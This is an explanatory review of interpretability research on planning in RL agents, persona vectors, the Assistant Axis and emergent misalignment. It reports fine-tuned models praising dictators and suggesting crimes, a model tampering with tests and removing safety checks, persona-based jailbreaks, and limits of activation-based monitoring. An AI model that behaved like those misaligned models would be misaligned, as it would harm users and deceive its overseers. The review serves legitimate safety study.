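The study then compared activations with and without cheese at different distances. In the later layers, the difference grew as the mouse approached the cheese, and it was largest in the layer that feeds the value head's estimate of future reward. That layer is the best available candidate for where context activates the cheese goal. The result is still weak evidence for shards, because nobody edited those activations to see whether the mouse's behavior depended on them. A planner that discounts later rewards should also show a larger difference when the cheese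 is close.

### What a planner should contain

Sokoban is a better game for finding a planner. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban well. The network remembers its earlier activations and runs its three layers three times before each move. Its training was model-free, meaning the developers never gave it an explicit model of the game to search with. It still solves more puzzles if it has to stand still for a few steps first, as a planner might, although elaborate habits could also produce that behavior.

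Bush and colleagues first defined planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence what the agent does. Because what happens on a Sokoban square depends on its neighbors, they then predicted that the network would store its plan square by square. The activations for each square should encode the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never".

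That prediction could easily have failed. For each square, Bush and colleagues trained a probe on the 32 activations at that position in a layer to choose among five answers (up, down, left, right and never). As a control, they trained probes on the board itself to check whether a probe could work out the answer without the network's activations. The probes on the activations did far better.

Drawing the probes' answers as arrows on the board maps the agent's plan. The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes can grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles, an obvious but impossible route appears first and a longer one replaces it. When the agent had to wait five steps, the arrows became more accurate at predicting its later actions. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker than the rest because it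 comes mainly from selected examples.

### Editing the plan

If the arrows are the agent's plan, changing them should change its route. Bush and colleagues built puzzles that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the whole puzzle by the long route. They tried this on 200 puzzles with two routes for the agent and 200 with two routes for a box.

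| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same edit with random vectors | Box takes the long route | Same edit with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, though their success rate varied widely between sets. Apparently, disturbing the activations along the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The probe vectors did much better in most cases, and examples of the edited agent's arrows show a new plan along the long route. The box edit in the first layer is the least convincing of the six edits.

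Bush and colleagues also checked copies of the network saved early in training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra waiting time only once the probes could decode its plans well, as one would expect if waiting helps by improving the plans.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had already found something similar in their own copy of this type of network. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, they reported that the network contains a plan that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the agent sometimes paces in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gives it more time to compute.

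Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then showed that one can read the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 that hold future moves. For example, a high activation at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right.

To test these labels, the researchers erased what a set of channels had stored from earlier steps, but still let the channels respond to the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The 59 might have mattered more simply because there are more of them, so the researchers also tried a random 37 of the 59, and the reduction was still 41.3%.

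Their results also give reason to be cautious about probes. When they edited the agent's path to change its next move, editing the channels worked 53% of the time, while edits based on earlier probes worked 21% of the time. For boxes, the gap was much smaller (86% against 83%). They concluded that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Because the plan is stored in identifiable channels, the researchers could examine the weights that build it. Some weights extend a route by one square in its current direction, and others let it turn. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When they removed the weights connecting two competing channels, both routes stayed active.

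According to this account, the network's weights extend routes square by square, so strengthening them should help it maintain longer routes. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but when the researchers multiplied those weights by 1.4, it solved a 40×40 puzzle. They also found the same main components in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

### Planning and having one goal

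The planner frame combines two claims, that the agent searches for a route and that it does so to maximize one utility function. The Sokoban studies strongly support the first claim but not the second. However, Taufeeque and colleagues describe their network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning, and they compare its path activations to a learned value function.

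The researchers themselves say, however, that these activations don't record how long a route is, even though each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 in training. The agent prefers short routes because they usually connect a box to a target sooner, and it tends to take the first route that connects. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. An agent that compared the total reward of each route would have had no reason to switch. So the network has a good planning procedure whose results usually agree with the reward, but it doesn't have an explicit utility function.

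The Sokoban studies also can't reveal a second goal as the maze did, because they included no pair of goals as easy to confuse as the cheese and the corner. They tested how the agent reaches its goal and largely assumed what that goal was.

An agent could therefore have several contextual goals and plan carefully toward whichever one is active. Turner accepts this, saying that shard agents can be "very consequentialist" because they choose by modeling consequences. He distinguishes this from running a search that optimizes the same objective in every situation. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that finding a plan inside a network isn't evidence against shards. To provide that evidence, someone would have to show that the objective stays the same when the context changes.

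*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* is closer to that test. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million weights. It plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which it gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. If the agent reasons toward whatever goal it currently has, researchers might be able to find that goal in its activations and replace it with another.

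The probes identified likely goals accurately, but so did control probes given only the game's current observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make its next goal obvious. Steering with the probes' vectors didn't make the agent pursue other goals either. The network may still represent its goals in a form the probes couldn't read, but the planner frame's prediction failed here, on much the same control that the Sokoban agent passed.

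Editing the weights worked better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on narrow tasks, such as hunting cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed into the original. Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights were enough for the original to match the fine-tuned copy. Each set of weights served a particular goal, and the researcher found no common set that could direct the agent toward whichever goal the researcher chose. The researcher tentatively interprets this as a collection of reflexes, like shards that activate in certain conditions. Weights from an agent trained to hunt cows should help with hunting cows, so the interesting result is how few were needed, though even that might reflect fine-tuning more than how the original agent chose its goals.

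### A wager about stronger agents

In 2023, a reader of TurnTrout's maze posts argued that the mouse was too weak an agent to provide much evidence. The reader predicted that as agents improve, at or below human-level ability, it will become simpler and more accurate to describe them as choosing actions by how well the consequences serve a goal than as bundles of shards. TurnTrout disagreed and offered to bet. He thought shards already described GPT-4 and humans better.

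Turner also denied that the mouse's network was too weak, since a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer had learned to get the cheese every time in training. But he thought the network's design practically ruled out an explicit search algorithm, because search is awkward to represent in a deep network of learned filters. The Sokoban results weaken this argument somewhat. Most of them come from networks with memory, a substantially different design, but Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a type of filter network without that memory.

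The reader proposed training an agent with DreamerV3 on the mouse's task, then measuring how often it found cheese outside the usual area. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains one network to model the world, another to estimate future reward and a third to act. The original mouse found cheese outside the usual area about 69% of the time.

| Success rate outside the usual area | Reader | Turner |
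|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | Would bet at even odds | "Somewhat surprised" |
| Above 99% | Would bet at 1:4, implying 20% | "Very surprised" |

Turner had offered to read more about the algorithm and give his own odds, but the exchange doesn't include any. If "somewhat surprised" means 25% and "very surprised" means 5%, a success rate above 90% would double the odds in favor of the reader's view, and one above 99% would quadruple them. A rate of 90% or less would favor Turner's view by only 1.5 to 1. Turner said the result wouldn't do much to strengthen or weaken shard theory for language models, partly because those models were improving largely through more data and parameters, not fancier reinforcement learning. That reason has since weakened. Bush and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a language model that acquired its reasoning abilities mainly through reinforcement learning.

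Nobody appears to have published the experiment. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) examined the internals of the right algorithm, but to study its memory. Sobotka found small circuits, some with as little as 0.16% of the original weights, that preserved full performance on the tasks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a rebuilt version of the cheese game in which researchers can set how often the cheese appears at a random position instead of in a corner, but it compares training methods and doesn't test the reader's prediction about DreamerV3.

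The experiment would settle the bet more easily than the disagreement behind it, because an agent that always found the cheese might be a planner with one goal or might have a cheese shard that is active everywhere. Turner thought that scattering the cheese over 25 random squares in training might produce something close to such a shard. To tell these apart, the bettors would also have to say what they expected to find inside DreamerV3, such as a route to the cheese that one could read and edit like the routes in Sokoban. They would also have to say whether that route would still lead to the cheese in mazes where the original mouse heads for the corner.

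## Extracting a persona direction and testing whether it drives behavior

The vectors that redirected the maze mouse mostly changed where the network located the cheese. Researchers use the same kind of subtraction on language models to look for character traits, such as sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them even when they are wrong). The persona selection model holds that an assistant's behavior comes from a character that the network represents. If so, the character's traits should be readable from the network's activations, and changing those activations should change the assistant's behavior.

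A *persona vector* is a direction that researchers extract to represent one trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed the usual method at Anthropic in 2025, using two fairly small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information).

### From a description to a vector

The method starts with a plain-language description of the trait. An automated pipeline turns this description into opposing instructions, such as one to be evil and one to be harmless. The method also needs questions that could elicit the trait. For "evil", one question is what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash.

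The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, which follows the same protocol, combines 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction. Another language model grades how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100, and researchers discard answers that don't fit the instruction the model was given. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a vector for altruism and kept a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.

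For each remaining answer, researchers average the activations at one layer over all the answer's tokens. If *h* is this average, the persona vector is

*v* = mean of *h* over answers with the trait − mean of *h* over answers without it.

The projection measures how far another answer's activations lie along the vector:

*s* = (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖.

Here *h* · *v* means multiplying the matching numbers of *h* and *v* and adding the results, and ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*. To steer the model, researchers add *cv* to the activations, as with the mouse.

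Suppose a layer has only two activations and the trait is sycophancy. Under an instruction to flatter, the model gives three answers, with activations (5, 5), (3, 7) and (1, 0). The grader finds the third answer candid, so the researchers discard it, and the other two have a mean of (4, 6). The answers written under an instruction to be candid have a mean of (1, 2). The vector is

(4, 6) − (1, 2) = (3, 4),

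and its length is 5. If the researchers had kept the third answer, the vector would have been (2, 2), which points in a different direction.

A new answer has activations (2, 6), so its projection is (2 × 3 + 6 × 4) / 5 = 6. The candid answers average 2.2 and the sycophantic ones 7.2, so this answer is probably rather sycophantic. Steering with *c* = −0.5 changes the activations to (0.5, 4) and the projection to 3.5. The arithmetic guarantees this drop in the projection, so the test is whether the model's answer becomes more candid.

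Researchers also have to choose a layer, usually by steering at several and keeping one that works well. Sun and Zhang used layer 20 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B because steering there had stable effects that were easy to interpret. When researchers choose a layer this way, successful steering is weaker evidence that the direction drives behavior, so the final test should use new questions, as *Tracing Persona Vectors* does.

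### Reading a trait before the model shows it

The first internal claim is that the activations indicate a trait before the model expresses it. Anthropic tested this with system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The projection of the activations onto the trait's direction was higher on prompts where the model then gave an evil, sycophantic or invented answer. If it had been equally high before harmless answers, the claim would have failed.

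A vector that only detected an instruction to be evil might also have passed this test, because the test prompts, like the prompts used to build the vector, openly encouraged or discouraged the trait.

Fine-tuning gives a better test because the training data doesn't have to mention the trait. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a dataset that contained only math questions with mistaken answers, and it became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. Across their training sets, changes in a trait correlated strongly with shifts in the activations along its vector. We wouldn't expect this correlation if the vector only detected instructions to show the trait.

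They also used the vectors to make predictions before training. For each training set, they calculated

projection difference = mean projection of the answers in the set − mean projection of the model's own answers.

A large positive difference means the training set would push the model toward the trait. Anthropic tested this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with language models. Models trained on the samples with the highest differences showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and those trained on the samples with the lowest differences usually showed less. The pattern held even after another language model removed samples that openly showed the trait.

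This is fairly strong evidence, because the researchers ranked the samples before training and the ranking could have failed to predict the results. The ranking also turned up samples that few people would have flagged, such as requests for romantic roleplay, which activated the sycophancy vector. But prediction doesn't establish cause, so testing for cause requires an intervention.

### What steering changes

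If the direction helps cause the trait, adding it should make the model express the trait without being told to. In Anthropic's examples, a model steered with the evil vector talks about unethical acts, one steered with the sycophancy vector flatters the user, and one steered with the hallucination vector invents information. Answers that stayed the same or only became garbled would have counted against the claim.

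A language model usually grades these answers, and it may reward what the model says rather than what it does. Sun and Zhang checked for this by having Qwen2.5-7B play games in which it had to choose a number. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when they added three times the altruism vector. Its explanations changed too. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer when they subtracted three times the vector, and hardly ever when they added it.

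The model's words and choices didn't always change together, though. In a game about making amends for a $100 loss, strong steering tripled the altruism ratings but increased the payment by only half. A forgiveness vector did worse, because it changed how the model talked without making its choices more forgiving. As Sun and Zhang steered harder, the grader rated the model as more forgiving of a partner who had betrayed it, but the model trusted that partner with less money and wrote about rebuilding confidence through small, careful steps.

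Steering can also damage general ability. When Anthropic subtracted a vector from a model that had picked up a bad trait during fine-tuning, the trait weakened, but the model did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This makes the causal result a little harder to interpret, because steering that makes a model less capable probably changes more than the intended trait.

### Steering during training

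Anthropic avoids this problem with *preventative steering*, which adds the bad trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The company compares this to a vaccine. Suppose the training answers would raise the model's projection on sycophancy from 2 to 7. If the researchers add the extra 5 with the vector, fine-tuning needs to change the weights less to produce that increase. When they remove the vector, the projection should fall back toward 2.

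Preventative steering tests whether fine-tuning produces the trait largely by shifting activations along this vector. If the model acquired the trait in some unrelated way, supplying the vector would do little to prevent it. In Anthropic's experiments, preventative steering limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU. In a preliminary run on correct medical advice, the model steered with the evil vector scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 68.8 for ordinary fine-tuning and 72.4 for the original model.

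In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on the same two models and a larger one, and measured whether the models still refused harmful requests. Fine-tuning on data that showed a trait raised that trait's score from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table gives the results at the strongest setting they tried. The last two columns show results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, for the models trained with hallucination data.

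| Model | Sycophancy with steering | Hallucination with steering | Harmful requests that succeed, no steering | Harmful requests that succeed, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering suppressed the traits only partly, so either the steering was too weak or fine-tuning also produced the traits in other ways. More surprisingly, the hallucination vector affected refusals far more than hallucination. MMLU scores and answer coherence barely changed, so someone who checked only those would have missed the effect on refusals.

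This counts against the separability claim that researchers can adjust hallucination without changing anything else. The side effect was welcome here, but the sycophancy vector slightly increased successful attacks on Llama (from 8.2% to 11.9%), and for each model at least two safety tests moved in opposite directions. Tang and colleagues suspect that training on hallucination data had itself weakened refusals, and that steering mostly counteracted this. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise, though the fall from 91.2% to 6.3% is unlikely to be.

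### An axis for the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues looked for the activations that represent whole characters rather than single traits, and asked where the Assistant lies among them. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The experiment used 275 roles, from consultants and gamers to ghosts and hives. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts for each role, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. A grader separated answers in which the model fully took on the role from those in which it showed some of the role but still identified as an AI. Averaging the activations for each kind of answer gave up to two vectors per role.

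Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component was very similar in all three models, with bards, ghosts and hermits at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. When they added the default Assistant, it fell within 3% of the edge of the range, on the consultants' side. On the next nine components, it was much nearer the middle.

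This result was not guaranteed, since the main difference between characters could have been good versus evil or old versus young, with the Assistant somewhere in the middle. However, the analysis included separate vectors for full and partial role-play. In partial role-play the model still presents itself as an AI, so the first component may partly reflect how the role-play was sorted.

Lu and colleagues define the *Assistant Axis* by subtraction:

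*v*(Assistant) = mean activations of the default Assistant − mean of the vectors for full role-play.

This puts the Assistant at one end by construction, so the evidence comes from the axis's close match to the first component, which nobody had told to separate the Assistant from the rest. The match has a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

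To test whether the axis affects behavior, the researchers gave the models roles close to the Assistant, such as economist or debugger. A model in such a role normally still says it is a language model. When steered away from the Assistant, Qwen said as an economist that it was born in São Paulo, and as a debugger that it was Alex Carter and had over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama's and Gemma's responses mystical and theatrical. The invented personal histories suggest that the axis represents more than a writing style.

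Steering toward the Assistant had the opposite effect. Without steering, 1,100 prompts designed to get harmful answers by assigning the model a character likely to give them succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the character. Steering toward the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers, mostly because the models engaged with the question but answered harmlessly.

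A model's position on a single axis can still leave out much about its persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that bring out the Assistant when researchers activate them. On average, these features were active in about 82% of samples from the Assistant, but also in about 57% of samples in which the model played someone else. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every character. In this study, then, a model playing a role seemed to keep much of the Assistant. Lu and colleagues themselves think that the assumption that the Assistant corresponds to a single direction is probably flawed, and that the weights may hold parts of it that never appear in the activations.

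### The axis before post-training

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis comes from pre-training. They ran answers written by the post-trained Gemma through its base model and found nearly identical components. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models processed the same text, and answers written as a ghost already differ from answers written as a consultant.

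Their other test avoids this problem. They took the axis from post-trained models, added it to the base models of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had the base models continue phrases such as "My job is to". The continuations described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. If post-training had created the axis, adding it to a base model should have had little meaningful effect. In the base models, the axis apparently already represented a helpful human professional, and post-training may later have added the idea of being an AI.

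Trait vectors also appear early in pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracted them from successive checkpoints of OLMo-3 and found working ones after 0.22% of pre-training. Earlier checkpoints couldn't be tested because they didn't write well enough to produce usable answers. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humor vector barely worked by the end of pre-training.

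The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they could steer the finished model. So two directions can differ a good deal and still push a model toward the same trait.

### Drift during a conversation

If the Assistant is one character among many, a long conversation might move the model away from it. Lu and colleagues tested this claim by running 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other language models playing the user. A projection on the axis that stayed level on every subject would have refuted the claim. The model's projection stayed in the Assistant's usual range during coding and writing help, but fell well below it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

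Much of the movement called "drift" is a response to the user's latest message rather than a gradual slide. A statistical model given only that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous answer. In one conversation, a prompt had Qwen take on the role of a broker of insider information, and it answered unethical requests. After several ordinary questions about how to do research, its projection returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

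The projection might partly reflect subject matter, since emotional conversations and coding differ in topic as well as in the character speaking. Lu and colleagues therefore checked whether it predicts compliance with harmful requests. They gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The farther its first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often it complied, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Models near the Assistant end very rarely complied. But a model playing an angel and one playing a demon were about equally far from that end, and the demon complied more often. Distance from the Assistant end therefore shows that the usual character is weaker, but it doesn't identify the character that replaced it.

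The researchers also intervened with *activation capping*, which changes the activations only when the projection falls too low. If *v* is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest projection allowed, then

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0).

If τ = 5 and the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3*v* and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers set τ near the Assistant's typical value and capped eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. Capping cut harmful answers to the character prompts by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of math, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

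They also replayed troubling conversations with capping on. In one, a distressed simulated user had grown attached to Llama and spoke of leaving the world behind, and the uncapped model endorsed this. With capping, it recognized the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. These replays are good evidence that low projections contributed to the bad answers, because the user's messages were the same both times. But they are a few selected cases, and they don't show that the cap restores only the Assistant's character.

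### Which traits a vector can move

Most research on persona vectors covers only a few traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tests 53 on two models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It calls a trait *natural* if the model scores at least 70 out of 100 on it without steering, and steering adds at most 10 points. A trait is *steerable* if its score starts below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. It is *intractable* if its score starts below 70 and steering hardly changes it, or if the method can't produce a usable vector.

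| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: steerable, natural, intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable, natural, intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior as a clinician | 10, 6, 1 | 10, 6, 1 |
| General style and personality | 16, 3, 0 | 7, 7, 4 |
| Teaching young children | 2, 6, 0 | 1, 7, 0 |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent | 0, 9, 0 | 0, 9, 0 |

The natural traits are mostly desirable in an assistant. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the clinician traits desirable, including all six natural ones. Steering worked best on exaggerated or unwanted traits, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

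Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering acts on departures from a model's defaults rather than on the defaults themselves. The evidence for this is weaker than the table makes it look. A trait that already scores 90 has little room to rise, and they didn't systematically subtract the vectors to see whether traits the models show by default would fall. They also found that they could reproduce about nine in ten of their labels without steering, using only a trait's starting score and whether the model refused to produce examples. So the labels mostly describe what the models do by default. The study also had no random vectors as a control, and gpt-oss-20b graded the answers, including its own.

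Failing to extract a vector for a trait is poor evidence that a network doesn't represent it. The model gpt-oss-20b yielded no vector for evil because it refused to write the evil answers needed for the subtraction. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted one from a version someone else had fine-tuned to prioritize completing tasks over honesty and consent. Adding that vector to the original model raised its average evil score to 62, though the model still refused some requests after noting in its written reasoning that it was heading toward something harmful.

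### Does each trait have one direction?

For many traits, adding some direction reliably strengthens the trait, at least in the default Assistant. "One direction per trait" is correct for those traits in that sense, but not if it means that each trait has a single direction that researchers can turn up or down independently, whatever character the model is playing.

*PERSONA*, a 2026 paper, comes closest to the stronger version. It treats traits as roughly perpendicular directions that researchers can scale, add and subtract. This method scored 9.60 on a test of personality control, almost the same as fine-tuning, which scored 9.61. That is good evidence that the arithmetic is useful, but a method can have a high average score and still fail in some cases.

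When Sun and Zhang subtracted up to twice the altruism vector, the model became only slightly more selfish, and when they subtracted more, it offered more money in two of the games. If altruism and selfishness were opposite ends of one line, subtracting more should have made the model more selfish. Sun and Zhang suggest that the two may lie in different directions, though very strong steering also makes the model less coherent.

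Adding two trait vectors together also often fails to produce both traits. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of their 19 general traits. Both traits appeared at close to full strength in 64 of the 171 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both fell sharply in 40. In all 40, both traits were steerable. Since the vectors were both added at full strength, some of these failures may come from the size of the combined vector rather than a conflict between the traits.

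There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that steering can identify a single direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that for a small push, the change in a model's output is approximately *cJv*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each activation. If some other vector *u* has no effect on the output, so that *Ju* = 0, then

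*J*(*v* + *u*) = *Jv*,

and *v* + *u* steers exactly as well as *v*. In the two-activation example, suppose the later layers ignore the second activation. Then (3, 4), (3, 0) and (3, −20) all steer identically. They give very different projections, however, so a vector that steers well may still be a poor monitor.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on five traits by adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vector, which made little difference. But the random vectors had a length of 1, and the steering vectors may have been much longer, in which case adding the random vectors would be expected to change little. Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54) and had similar effects, but this could also happen if both vectors did very little. The experiments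 are weaker evidence than the algebra, which is enough to show that successful steering doesn't make a direction unique.

Researchers normally extract trait vectors while the model is playing the Assistant. The most serious challenge comes from *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026), which extracted them again while the model played other personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the persona, and the changes were consistent across traits. The vectors also differed in how they steered the model, and probes differed in how well they detected the trait. If each trait had one fixed direction, the new vectors should have matched the old ones apart from noise.

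Personas seem to share a representation of preference. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* also steered six other personas with the direction its probe had learned from the Assistant, adding it to the words describing one task and subtracting it from the words describing the other. On average, the chance that the model chose the first task rose from about 5% when steered strongly against it to about 95% when steered strongly toward it. For the Assistant, a random direction of the same size had no effect.

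But the shared direction seems to represent whatever the current persona favors. Adding it in open-ended conversation made an evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the Assistant was. A developer using the direction to monitor an assistant would therefore need to know which persona the model was playing to interpret the reading. Directions extracted from the Assistant may be least reliable when the model has stopped playing the Assistant, which is when a warning would be most useful.

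## Testing whether fine-tuning works by changing the persona

Steering experiments start from a trait that researchers have chosen, but fine-tuning can change a model's character without anyone choosing a trait. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, praising dictators, recommending crimes and arguing for the enslavement of humans. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the measured rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment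 largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the effect.

According to the persona selection model, the insecure code is evidence about what kind of character would write it. In terms of model internals, this means that narrow fine-tuning amplifies features for characters the network already represented. For this to be true, the features must exist before the fine-tuning, they must become more active on unrelated questions afterwards, and the increase must help cause the bad answers. The claim would have failed if the features whose activity rose most had concerned only code, or if steering with them had had no effect.

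### What changed inside GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested the claim at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in any of eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, also made it broadly misaligned, so the effect isn't limited to code. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

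They then compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of GPT-4o's base model as it processed pre-training text. Next, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature, they calculated

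change = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before.

They ranked the features by this change, averaged over nine misaligned models, and steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. They then kept the ten that could produce the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

The most effective of the ten had only the tenth-largest increase. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules), especially those in which the user tells the model to play an unrestricted character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned.

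This is good evidence for the second and third parts of the claim. Some of the ten best features out of 1,000 would probably look effective by luck, but luck wouldn't explain why the same features also suppressed misalignment in models trained on different data. The evidence that the feature existed before fine-tuning is also fairly direct, since the SAE found it in a base model. But that also made the SAE unlikely to reveal a feature that fine-tuning had created, so the experiment shows that existing features contribute but doesn't rule out that new ones do too.

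Reinforcement learning gives a separate reason to think that the character was in the model before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, and it too became misaligned. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information about how a villain talks than thousands of written examples. Yet in its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona" or named characters from well-known jailbreaks.

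### One bad persona or several

Most of the other features on the list concern sarcasm, including sarcastic advice, sarcasm in fiction and scathing reviews. Wang and colleagues call three of them "sarcastic persona" features because they seem to represent a consistently sarcastic character. That is plausible, but a feature could also represent a sarcastic tone without representing a character.

The features also have different effects. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, while steering with a satire feature did reduce its accuracy. Training on obviously bad advice, such as never seeing a doctor, raised the sarcasm features and led to more absurd answers. Training on subtly bad advice tended to raise a feature for understatement instead.

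These differences fit a claim about several character features better than a claim that fine-tuning activates a single villain persona. The claim about several features can also fail in more ways, because it has to predict which features a given training set will raise and which misbehavior will follow. Wang and colleagues found some matches of this kind after the fact, and they describe their understanding of the relationship as limited.

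### Predicting misalignment

The activation of the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones in the main set of experiments. But Wang and colleagues had picked the feature by examining many of the same misaligned models, which makes the result less impressive.

Training sets that mixed good and bad examples gave a better test. With health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were bad, and with code, once 75% were. But the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when only 5% were bad, even though those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The increase could count as a false alarm about those particular models, but it was a correct warning about the training data, since a higher share of bad examples did produce misalignment.

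Another case supports the idea that the toxic persona feature can give an early warning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks by tampering with the tests. This model also scored 0% for misalignment, but the feature had become more active. In other evaluations, the model was more likely to claim to have used tools it lacked and to remove safety checks. The feature's increased activation was at least a hint of these changes, which the misalignment score missed.

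### Restoring alignment with a few examples

If fine-tuning mostly makes one character more prominent, a little evidence for a different character should reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned on insecure code, this time using secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment had dropped to 0.1%, with a single ambiguous answer counted as misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, reducing misalignment to 0.5%.

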